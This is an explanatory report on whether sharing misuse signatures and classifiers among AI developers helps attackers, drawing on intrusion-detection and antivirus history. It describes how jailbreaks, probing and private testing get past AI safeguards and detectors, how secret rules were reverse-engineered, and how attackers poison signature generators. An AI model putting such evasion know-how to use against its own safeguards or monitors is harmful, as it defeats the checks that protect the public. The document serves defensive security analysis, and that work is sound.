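# Whether Sharing Misuse Signatures Between AI Developers Helps Attackers Adapt

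## Signatures, misuse classifiers and what AI developers share

Companies that sell access to large AI models run detectors on them to catch people seeking help with building weapons, breaking into computers or committing fraud. Since 2025 several of the biggest companies have exchanged information about such misuse, and some developers have published detectors that anyone can run. Computer security firms have done much the same for decades with malicious software, fake websites and network attacks. There has always been a worry that information that helps defenders recognise an attack may also help attackers disguise the next one. How far that worry applies to AI depends on what the companies share, who can see it, and how fast attackers would have adapted anyway.

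### Two kinds of detector

The simpler kind is a signature, a stored pattern taken from a known attack and matched against new input. Imagine a mail filter that blocks every message containing the sentence "You have won a free cruise". The filter takes very little computing power, and nearly everything it blocks is spam, since few honest messages contain those words. But it misses a message that offers a complimentary week at sea. Anyone who reads the rule can immediately see what it blocks and what it misses.

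A learned classifier is a model trained on examples to label input as harmful or harmless, with no explicit list of patterns. Someone could build a mail filter this way from a few thousand messages users marked as junk and a few thousand they kept. It would probably also stop the message about a week at sea, which resembles the junk in many small ways. But nobody can read a rule off the filter, and even its builders may not know why it stopped one message and let another through.

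A misuse classifier is a machine-learning system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks or flags harmful ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Classifiers often have to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

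A detector can miss an attack, or it can produce a false positive by blocking or flagging harmless input. A learned classifier typically gives each input a score, and the operator sets the score at which the system blocks it. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Because misuse is rare, the innocent users who are blocked can quickly outnumber the attackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten conversations in a million are harmful and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In those million conversations, it will raise about a thousand false alarms and find at most ten real cases. So a developer who hears of a new evasion can't just block everything that looks a bit like it.

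In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared outside the government. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on hundreds of prompts. It used synthetic prompts to protect the agency's secrets and users' conversations.

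Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in this test, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted that the other 5.2% of harmful conversations passed as benign. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the absence of false positives in a test with so few harmless prompts, out of a few hundred in total, is weak evidence about false positives in use. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic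 gave no false positive rate for live traffic.

### How sharing could speed attackers up

Adaptation time is how long it takes, or how much it costs, to find a working evasion of a detector after it is deployed. Cost is often easier to measure. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

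Sharing can help attackers adapt faster if it discloses what a detector looks for. Disclosure matters most for signatures. An attacker who reads the cruise rule knows which sentence to avoid, but would learn much less from being told that a classifier was trained on junk mail.

Attackers who get hold of the detector, or a copy of it, can also test variants against it before they attack. Learned classifiers are hard to interpret, which limits what attackers can learn from disclosure, but this gives little protection against testing because attackers only need to see which variants pass.

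Sharing a detector also lets an attacker reuse one evasion against every company that runs it, even if the detector never leaks. If five companies kept a common classifier secret, an attacker who got past it by trial and error at one company would also get past it at the other four.

Attackers can probe a live service whether or not its owner shares anything, so the harm from sharing should be measured against what they can already learn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a rival AI company that wanted to extract the written reasoning of Claude models. The company sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company then built a larger operation on the ones that had worked. Attackers who probe this way lose accounts and leave a record for the developer to study, which is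 presumably how Anthropic learned of the case. An attacker with a private copy of the detector avoids both problems. The harm from sharing is that added advantage, which may be large or small depending on how freely attackers could already probe.

AI is also shortening the time attackers need to adapt, whether or not developers share signatures. In the same report, Anthropic described an espionage operation that it linked to Russia. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get past traditional detections faster than defenders write them. If so, sharing signatures can speed up attackers' adaptation by less, and the case for blocking quickly is stronger.

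### What defenders gain, and a break-even point

In return, sharing lets a company block attacks that only other companies have seen. The company can also block attacks sooner, because it starts from a finished analysis.

Coverage matters because one developer's safeguards can push attackers to another developer's models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up when the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

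An example with invented numbers helps to weigh the gains against the risk. Five developers face a new jailbreak technique, and each, working alone, takes 30 days to block it. Each day the technique works against one developer counts as one developer-day of exposure, so the total is 5 × 30 = 150 developer-days. With sharing, the first developer blocks the technique on day 10 and the other four on day 11, which reduces the total to 10 + (4 × 11) = 54.

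Now let the attackers respond. Without sharing, they need 60 days to replace a technique, so every 60 days bring another 150 developer-days of exposure, or 2.5 per calendar day. With sharing, they replace it every T days, and the exposure is 54/T per calendar day. Sharing loses only if 54/T is greater than 2.5, which means T below 21.6. The attackers would have to adapt in under about 22 days, nearly three times as fast as before. (Starting their clock at the block, and not at the old technique's first use, barely moves the figure: it comes to about 21 days.)

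The calculation assumes that every developer-day does equal harm, which is surely false. A day's access to a model that can give real help with a pathogen is worse than a day's access to a weak model. If the shared material mostly protects weak models, the figure of 54 overstates the benefit.

If all five companies would reach a block on day 30 whatever they did, sharing would save no time, because none would have anything to pass on before then. Pooling can save time if each company holds a fragment of the evidence and together they have enough by day 10. Sharing can also save time if the companies work at different speeds. Developers who would take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days alone also average 30 days, but the quickest can tell the rest on day 10.

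Two changes to the numbers shift the answer considerably. If the other four developers need until day 25 to retrain their own classifiers and check for false positives, exposure with sharing rises to 110 developer-days, and sharing increases total exposure once attackers adapt in under 44 days. Reusing a common detector does more damage than this delay and, on these numbers, is a bigger danger than anything the attackers read. If a typical new technique works against only two of five separately built detectors, but against all five developers when they use a common one, exposure without sharing is 60 developer-days every 60 days, or one a day. If sharing still produces 54 developer-days per technique, it increases total exposure as soon as attackers adapt in under 54 days, which is only slightly faster than the 60 days without sharing.

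### What the developers are known to exchange

Most of the known exchange runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out under three headings:

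- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks among the examples
- threats, such as possible attackers, their routes of attack and cyber-threat indicators
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of the models themselves that could cause large-scale harm

Only members take part in the agreement, which focuses on risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Before the agreement existed, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

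The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* confirms that members have used the agreement to exchange jailbreak repositories, threat information and safety protocols. The Forum has drawn on the exchange to write guidance on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and to create datasets for evaluating how models answer them. It planned to try the exchange with frontier AI companies outside its membership. It also wants to distribute tools it considers too sensitive to publish, so it evidently takes the risk of disclosure seriously.

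The members have agreed to limit what recipients may do with shared material. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including improving systems that detect misuse, strengthening defences against known attacks, and generating synthetic training data to close known gaps. A member may therefore train its own classifier on another member's jailbreaks. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements across member firms, but it gives no counts or times, so outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak found at one company is blocked at the others within a day or a month. In the invented example above, much of the result depended on that delay.

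The exchange later expanded to cover a commercial threat, covert distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, and it is a normal technique when the owner consents. The companies object to rivals doing it secretly, through fake accounts and against the terms of service. They also argue that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The content of that information did not become public.

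A shared signature is unlikely to be a list of telltale prompts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes that each of the common methods also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. Information about accounts and networks looks more promising. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts behind a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one company's finding about a proxy network could well be useful to another. Such a finding may not stay useful for long, though. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

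Anthropic has also shared findings from individual cases. In one, it traced a network of fake dating apps that were built to defraud users and ran on several companies' models at once. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared relevant findings with the other AI companies. It also published network addresses and app names from the operation. The operators could read that list too, but they already knew someone had found them because they had lost their accounts.

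In 2025, Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Forum, as a blueprint that other developers could follow in partnership with the NNSA. A company that followed it would train its own classifier rather than copy Anthropic's. That classifier would make its own mistakes, so an evasion that worked against Claude would not automatically work against it.

The word "sharing" thus covers several quite different things, and they expose defenders to different degrees.

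| What a company hands over | Known case among AI developers | What attackers would gain from seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, such as jailbreaks that worked | The Forum's jailbreak repositories | Working attacks on any developer that has not yet blocked them, and a guide to what others will block soon |
| Indicators, such as network addresses and account details | The Forum's threat indicators, Anthropic's public reports | A warning to abandon those addresses and accounts |
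| Methods, such as how to build and test a classifier | Anthropic's plan for the nuclear classifier | Some knowledge of the design, with nothing to test against |
| A running classifier | Guard models, which are misuse classifiers released as separate models that any service can run (OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one) | A private copy for unlimited testing, and one evasion for every service that runs it |

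No public evidence has turned up of a live signature feed between rival AI developers, which would load one company's new detection rule straight into another's systems. The Frontier Model Forum mentions none in its announcements, and its *Publications* lists neither a feed nor a signature dataset. A private feed could exist, since the Forum keeps its exchange confidential. This does not cover the separate programmes against child abuse and terrorist material, in which technology companies swap fingerprints, short codes computed from content so that similar content gets a similar code.

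### Proposals to widen the circle

Several plans would bring governments or many more companies into the sharing. The US administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, modelled on those that other American industries use to pool warnings of attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly responsible for it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA didn't know when the centre would be ready. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims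 Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group deals with flaws in software rather than the misuse of AI models.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre where government and developers would work from the same information. Her main concern is biology. Cyberattacks are common and companies already have ways to warn each other about them, but knowledge of who is seeking biological weapons, and how, is highly classified. She points to related proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. Such a centre would mainly tell developers whom and what to look for, much as the NNSA's indicators did, and each developer could still build its own detector.

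In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), argued that building on existing trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell each other. He has a stake in the existing channel, but the risk of leaks gives his caution some independent support, since each added recipient is another place from which a jailbreak repository could leak. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team (the group that probes its models for dangerous abilities), told lawmakers companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new threats, including channels to one another.

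A shared way to describe jailbreaks would help any of these schemes. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a scale in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Companies could use it to rank warnings without sharing the jailbreaks themselves.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that goes furthest towards open publication. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, put it forward in August 2026. Under the proposal, which is still a draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE could then publish reusable tests and detection rules where appropriate.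 Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports SAFE but doubts that rules will capture many of the problems with AI agents, because agents' failures often vary from one run to the next and leave "no signature to match". Where a published rule does capture a problem, attackers could read it on the same day as everyone else.

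## Public and secret rules in network intrusion detection

In the early 2000s, the two leading systems for detecting attacks on computer networks were Snort and RealSecure. Snort was free and anyone could read its rules, while Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold RealSecure commercially and kept its rules secret. Both looked for the same attacks in the same kind of traffic, so researchers could test them with identical attacks to see whether secret rules were harder to evade.

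### How a rule matches traffic

A network intrusion detection system sits where a network's traffic has to pass and inspects every packet, the small unit in which computers send data. Most of these systems rely on signatures, which people in the field call rules. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) describes the rule format that Snort shares with Suricata, a newer open-source system. Each rule starts with a header with the protocol, the addresses and ports the traffic travels between, and the action to take on a match, such as raising an alert or dropping the packet. The rest of the rule specifies what to look for inside the packet, typically a string of bytes in a certain place, and adds notes for the analyst who receives the alert.

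The system acts only if every condition in the rule holds, so an attack that avoids even one of them gets through. How easy this is depends on what the rule describes. Some rules describe text that happens to appear in one known exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. Others describe the flaw itself, for example by matching any request longer than the server can safely handle. A rule about the flaw is much harder to get around because every working attack has to trigger the flaw, but it takes more skill to write and may match harmless traffic. Rule writers still face this trade-off. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) notes that broad rules produce false positives and narrow ones miss variants of the same behaviour.

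Snort's source code and its large set of rules were public. ISS shipped RealSecure's rules only in compiled form. *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, 2005) gives three reasons why vendors hid their rules. Attackers who knew the rules could craft attacks that didn't match them. They could also send floods of harmless traffic that did match, until analysts stopped paying attention to alerts. And competitors could copy rules that had taken experts a long time to write. The worry about competitors may have been reason enough without any concern about attackers, since vendors refused to show their rules even to researchers who offered useful feedback.

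ISS did not disclose RealSecure's rules, but anyone could download an evaluation version of the product from the company's website. Attackers could therefore test against it in private.

### Ten exploits against both systems

Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, ran the same experiment on Snort and RealSecure. They chose ten publicly available exploits covering five protocols and targets running Linux, Windows and OpenBSD. For each exploit, a program could generate from about a hundred to several hundred thousand variants. The researchers launched variants at vulnerable machines on an isolated network while both systems monitored the traffic with all their signatures enabled. They checked whether each attack had worked and discarded those that hadn't, because a failed attack that raises no alarm is not evidence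 of evasion. They stopped testing an exploit once a working variant had escaped a system.

Both systems detected all ten exploits in their original form. Variants of six escaped Snort, and variants of nine escaped RealSecure.

These results don't show that secrecy made RealSecure worse. Vigna and colleagues warn against ranking the two systems, because their program explored only part of the range of possible variants. The systems also differed on only three exploits, which escaped RealSecure but not Snort. Six others escaped both systems, and both caught the remaining one. All three exploits that only RealSecure missed used the same weakness in how it read web requests, so ISS might have closed the gap by fixing a single bug.

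The experiment counts against the idea that secret rules gave strong protection. The program generated the variants without using either system's rules, and the researchers checked for alerts. This worked as well against the closed system as against the open one. An independent evaluation had found similar versions of both products quite resistant to evasion, but it applied many of the same techniques by hand. Automation seems to have made the difference, since a program can try combinations that no person would have the patience to test.

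But because the program didn't use Snort's public rules, the experiment can't show how much reading them would have helped. An attacker who studied them first might have evaded Snort with more than six exploits, or with the same six in far fewer attempts. The researchers also didn't report how long the search took, so adaptation times can't be compared. They didn't report false positives either, and a system can catch more variants simply by raising more alarms.

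Vigna and colleagues suggest one reason so many rules failed. When a new attack becomes public, vendors have to supply a signature as fast as they can, so its author may describe only the exploit in circulation and miss other ways of using the same flaw. A signature exchange that puts speed above all else could spread these hasty rules widely, and they would stop the original attack but not a modified one.

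### What it took to uncover the secret rules

Vigna and Robertson also co-wrote the 2005 paper, which examined how much an attacker gains from knowing the rules, a question their experiment had left open. Mutz and colleagues argue that the main gain is knowing which changes to an attack will matter. An attacker who can't read the rules may spend a long time disguising a part of the attack that no rule checks.

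The researchers' main example was a flaw in Apache, then the most widely used web server. Snort had two public rules for it, and each matched text from one known exploit rather than the flaw itself. The researchers read the rule that applied to their exploit and evaded it easily. A separate component of Snort then raised an unexpected alert, but its code was also public, so they read it and evaded that component too.

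They then tried the same modified attack, built to evade Snort, on RealSecure, which raised all three alerts it had raised for the original. ISS had evidently written its own rule for the flaw rather than copying Snort's. This is a single case, but it suggests that writing detectors separately limits the reuse of evasions.

To get past RealSecure, the researchers first hoped to extract its signatures in bulk. They expected to find a file of rules, or at least a list in the computer's memory, but found neither because ISS had turned every rule directly into program instructions. This made automatic extraction about as hard as getting a computer to understand an arbitrary program. But they could record what the sensor did while it processed a particular attack and work out which checks came just before the alert. They used this method to recover the logic behind individual signatures and get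 the Apache attack through undetected. One of the three alerts didn't require this work because the description ISS supplied with the product contained enough information.

The hidden rules varied in quality. RealSecure's rule for the Apache flaw was better than Snort's because it looked for the flaw itself. Another RealSecure rule fired on any message above a certain length sent to a certain service, whatever the message contained, so an attacker could trigger it at will. Customers could not tell which of their rules were good and which were crude.

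Mutz and colleagues conclude that closed source does not necessarily give better protection against evasion. They acknowledge that their results cover only one commercial product. They also traced only a handful of its signatures, and ISS had made no obvious effort to disguise its code. A vendor that disguised its code might have kept its signatures secret for longer.

Secrecy made the researchers' work harder. They could read Snort's rules as plain text, but for RealSecure they had to write a special tracing tool and search through recordings millions of lines long. They don't report how long this took. A less skilled attacker might have given up, while a skilled one would have had to do most of the work only once, since the same tool works on the next signature. Secrecy therefore probably slowed attackers, the most skilled ones least, but nobody measured by how much.

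The method also required a copy of RealSecure to take apart. Attackers have no copy of a misuse classifier that runs only on an AI developer's own servers, although they may be able to imitate it from its answers. The RealSecure result therefore applies most directly to guard models, which anyone can download.

### Rules generated from attack samples

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread faster than people can write rules to detect it, so in the mid-2000s researchers tried to automate the writing. An automatic signature generator looks for byte patterns that are common in a pool of suspicious traffic and rare in a pool of normal traffic. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) reported that their generator could handle even worms that vary their contents on every infection attempt. It built signatures from several separate byte fragments that a worm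 must keep for its exploit to work.

A year later, the same three researchers explained why early success might not last. The first generators did very well against attackers who weren't trying to evade them, but wide deployment gives attackers an incentive to try (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006).

Attackers also have the means to mislead a rule generator, because they write the samples it learns from. Suppose a program writes the rules for the mail filter described earlier, and a spammer adds the word "marmalade" to every message about a free cruise. "Marmalade" and "cruise" are now both common in spam and rare in ordinary mail, so the program has no way to distinguish the word the spammer needs from the decoy. If its rule requires both words, the spammer can drop "marmalade" and get through. If the rule requires only one of them, the filter also blocks legitimate mail that mentions marmalade.

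Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that no generator of this type can avoid the problem. Suppose that the true signature consists of *n* patterns that must all be present, and that for each of them the attacker can arrange for *r* candidates (the real pattern and its decoys) to look equally plausible. Then the attacker can force any deterministic generator, meaning one that makes no random choices, into at least this many mistakes before it finds the true signature:

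*mistakes* ≥ *n* log₂ *r*

A mistake here is either a missed attack or a false positive. The formula follows from a halving argument. The attacker picks one of the *n* patterns and shows the generator a sample that contains half of that pattern's *r* candidates, along with everything else the signature could require. The sample is harmful if the real pattern is in that half and harmless otherwise. However the generator classifies the sample, some possible true signature makes that classification wrong, and the correction rules out only half of the candidates. Narrowing *r* candidates to one this way takes log₂ *r* mistakes, and the attacker can do the same for each of the *n* patterns.

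With invented values of four patterns and 1,000 candidates for each, the formula gives about 40 mistakes. A generator that makes random choices can at best halve that guaranteed minimum. The number is far higher if defenders rule out one type of error altogether. A generator that may never produce a false positive has to require every candidate pattern, and the attacker can drop the decoys one at a time, so it can miss 4 × 999 = 3,996 attacks. A generator that may never miss an attack can raise nearly a trillion false alarms. Most operators of misuse classifiers can tolerate very few false positives, so they are closer to the case with thousands of missed attacks than to the one with 40 mistakes.

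The same paper also contains some encouraging results for defenders. A generator using an existing algorithm can eventually find the true signature with only somewhat more mistakes than the minimum. Venkataraman and colleagues also show that the bound becomes much weaker when the parts of the true signature seldom appear together in normal traffic. Both the bound and the eventual success assume that the true signature stays the same. If the attackers switch to a different flaw, the generator has to start again. The bound also measures mistakes rather than time, and a generator facing a fast worm could make 40 mistakes very quickly.

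AI developers who retrain their classifiers on captured jailbreaks are also learning from material that attackers wrote, and the Frontier Model Forum's rules allow members to train on jailbreaks captured by other members. The formula doesn't apply directly, since a jailbreak rarely has a short list of patterns that must all be present. But a classifier could still learn a decoy, and sharing could spread that decoy from one company to the rest. Pooling could also reduce the risk, because examples from many unconnected attackers are less likely to contain the same decoy.

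### Modelling the attack or modelling normal traffic

Another problem for signatures is that one attack can take a very large number of forms. Polymorphic malware changes its form from copy to copy while doing the same thing. Attackers usually disguise code this way by scrambling most of it and attaching a short routine that unscrambles it. They can't scramble the routine too, because the computer has to be able to run it, so it is the natural target for a signature. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) examines how much these routines can vary.

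The Columbia University researchers took six programs that generate such disguises and produced 10,000 samples with each. They scored the variety of each program's samples on a scale where random data gets 1.00, and the scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. The weakest programs left long stretches of identical bytes in every sample, so one signature could have caught everything they produced. Samples from the strongest programs had almost nothing in common. The team then searched by computer for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as an unscrambling routine does. After several weeks, the search had found roughly two million different sequences and showed no sign of running out.

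Song and colleagues conclude that signatures worked at the time only because defenders isolated new samples and wrote signatures for them quickly, and that attackers would eventually outpace them. This is partly extrapolation. The argument rests on how widely the sequences were scattered, and two million is a minute sample of the 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte sequences (about a million billion billion). Real routines are also longer and more complicated. But the measurements of the six programs are direct evidence, and they suggest that a shared signature's value depends heavily on which program the attackers use. A signature could keep working against the weakest program even after attackers had read it, until someone improved the program, but would hardly work against the strongest even if no attacker had seen it.

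The Columbia team thought it more promising to model normal traffic and treat anything unusual as suspect. This kind of detector, called an anomaly detector, contains no list of attacks that could leak. But Fogla, Sharif and colleagues had already shown in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) that attackers could evade one such detector, PAYL, after learning from no more than 40 normal packets. They assumed the attacker knew which method PAYL used and could observe normal traffic to the target, and they cited complete knowledge of the model as one reason for their success.

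Fogla and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires little secrecy. Each installation would choose part of its method at random and keep that choice secret, much as the design of a lock can be public while every key is different. An attacker who knew the general design would still have to guess the choice. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results for this idea, but if it works, defenders could share how a detector operates at little risk, provided each kept part of its own copy private.

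### How long rules last in use

These experiments all took place in laboratories, and none followed real attackers responding to a published rule. Records from companies that run intrusion detection provide some indirect evidence.

Vermeer and colleagues studied a security company that monitored hundreds of networks with about 130,000 rules, some bought from outside suppliers and others written by its own staff. Most rules never changed in a way that affected detection, including 65% of the company's own rules and 97% of those from the organisation that maintains Snort's official rules. However, the researchers could follow the bought sets for only two or three years. More than 80% of the alerts came from 0.5% of the rules.

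About 85% of the rules never raised an alert. That could mean that attackers had learned to avoid them, that nobody tried those attacks on these customers, or that the records don't match up. The alert logs end in mid-2018, around the time the records of the bought rules begin, so many of these rules may not have been in use while the company was logging alerts.

How long a rule lasts seems to depend heavily on what it describes. Some public feeds list the addresses of known malicious servers, and *RuleAutoPilot* notes that their coverage falls as attackers move to new ones. The security company's records fit this pattern. Vermeer and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 updates from each set of rules. Every sampled update in the two sets from the supplier Emerging Threats added new intelligence, such as a changed address or a change in how some malware operates, while none in the official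 Snort set did.

The network addresses and account details that AI developers exchange would probably become outdated in the same way, but a description of the underlying weakness should remain useful for longer.

Public rules can need constant adjustment even when nobody is evading them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Long and Evans examined nine years of changes to two collections of rules that search computer logs instead of network traffic. Rule writers revised the detection logic of 56% of the rules, and for about a third of rules the revisions alternated between catching more attacks and producing fewer false positives. Counting every revision as a response to attackers would greatly overstate how fast attackers adapt.

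The best recent evidence on how well rules detect variants comes from *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), which reports on workshops with 60 participants, mostly computer security students. Participants wrote rules for several attacks and could test them only on the oldest or most common examples. The researchers then also ran the rules on newer, rarer and more complex examples, some of which used evasion techniques. The average participant's rules caught 59% of the malicious samples overall. Excluding a warm-up, the averages for the three main exercises were between 37% and 52%. Three experienced professionals did only slightly better overall, at 65%.

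None of the attacks in the workshops came from someone who had read the participants' rules. Many of the misses that people might blame on disclosure would therefore happen even if the rules were secret, because people write rules from the examples they have and attacks keep changing. The researchers also ran existing public rules on two of the exercises. The rules for one attack caught 67% of the samples, and the single rule for the other caught 25%. Attackers could read all of these rules equally well, so something other than disclosure must explain the difference.

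## Antivirus signatures, polymorphic malware and scanning services

Antivirus makers can't keep attackers from getting their detectors, because the software has to run on customers' computers and anyone can buy a copy. ISS had the same problem with the evaluation version of RealSecure, but antivirus makers have had it for more than thirty years and on a far larger scale. Their history shows how attackers behave when they can test in private, and what changes when each test has a downside for them.

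### From fixed signatures to emulation

The earliest viruses to infect program files made identical copies of themselves. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains how antivirus companies such as Symantec, where Nachenberg worked, detected them. A researcher took a signature from a sequence of instructions found in every copy of the virus and nowhere else.

Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a different key in each copy, so the short decryption routine was the only fixed part left to match. Signatures taken from such a short routine sometimes matched harmless programs. Vendors dealt with these false positives by having the scanner try to decrypt the body and examine it, which often worked because most virus writers used simple encryption.

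Polymorphic viruses, which first appeared in 1990, removed the last fixed part. Each carries a mutation engine, which writes a new unscrambling routine for every infection. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines. Vendors at first wrote a separate detection program by hand for each engine, which could take days or months. These programs slowed the scanner and caused more false positives because some routines looked like ordinary software.

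Around 1995, several companies began using a more general method called emulation. The scanner runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and lets the virus unscramble itself. It then searches the simulated memory for the body of the virus, which is the same in every copy. Song and colleagues later found that the number of possible unscrambling routines was practically endless, but this matters much less when the scanner doesn't have to recognise the routine.

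Emulation made the engines that virus writers had already built much less useful. Nachenberg estimated that a writer often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, while a researcher with an emulator could add detection for it in minutes or hours. His company sold the technique, however, and his article gives no tally of cases. He also described its weaknesses. A scanner can't run every program for five minutes, so it may stop before a slow virus reveals itself. Whole classes of polymorphic virus escaped emulation altogether, and they were potentially no harder to write than the ones it caught. Emulation therefore undid much of the attackers' earlier work but didn't necessarily make new methods harder to develop.

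### Malware that changes with every download

When a mutation engine travels inside the virus, defenders who catch one copy can take the engine apart and use it to generate as many samples as they like. In the 2000s, criminals began to keep the engine on a server, which sent a differently altered file to each victim. Defenders then saw only the files, and the criminals could change the engine whenever detection improved.

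As a result, an enormous number of malicious files were seen only once. Verizon's 2015 report on data breaches estimated that 70 to 90% of malware (malicious software) samples were unique to one organisation. In 2017, Microsoft said that about 96% of the malicious files its Windows Defender antivirus blocked had appeared only once, on a single computer. One signature may still catch several of these files, because files that differ by a single byte are counted separately, and Microsoft's product had blocked every file in its count. But the figures do mean that a list of exact files is nearly useless to anyone except the first victim, however quickly companies share it.

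Antivirus makers also began to monitor programs' behaviour, such as setting themselves to start with the computer or inserting code into other programs. Attackers can't evade this by altering a file's appearance. They have to change what the malware does, which takes more work and may mean giving up something they wanted. But legitimate updates and administrators' scripts do many of the same things, which makes malware harder to identify.

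Cloud lookups moved part of the detector to the vendor's servers, out of attackers' reach. An installed product checks unfamiliar files and web addresses against those servers. The vendor can then treat rarity as a warning sign, so giving every victim a unique file can make the attacker's files look more suspicious. Symantec could do this on a large scale because by the mid-2010s it had records of more than 400 million distinct programs from customers who had agreed to share the data.

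The vendor also learns from a lookup that someone has the file, so an attacker who tests malware with lookups switched on may expose it before the attack begins. If the attacker switches lookups off, the test shows only how part of the product will respond.

### Who tested on public services

VirusTotal is a website that checks a file with many antivirus products at once. According to ESET (2011), it opened in June 2004 with 11 products and had 43 by July 2011, when it was sending tens of thousands of suspect files to antivirus companies every day. It now uses over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. Anyone can upload a file for free and see each product's verdict, including the name it gives the threat.

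An attacker who uploads a file to VirusTotal can test it against most of the antivirus market in one step. But VirusTotal shares submissions with the companies whose products examined them, so the attacker also gives those companies a sample to study. Even paying customers can't easily avoid this sharing. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid service that keeps files confidential but leaves out the antivirus verdicts.

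Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) reported that the researcher Brandon Dixon had seen several hacking groups, two of them linked to state-sponsored operations, testing malware on VirusTotal before using it. If a product detected the file, the group altered it and tried again, and some groups revived old malware this way.

A larger 2015 study, *Needles in a Haystack* by Graziano, Canali and colleagues, showed that this wasn't confined to a few groups. The researchers started with 32 million submissions made from 2006 to 2013 to Anubis, a public sandbox that ran programs in a controlled environment and reported what they did. They removed files that were already in circulation, then looked for groups of nearly identical files that arrived within days of each other, as they would if an author were submitting successive versions.

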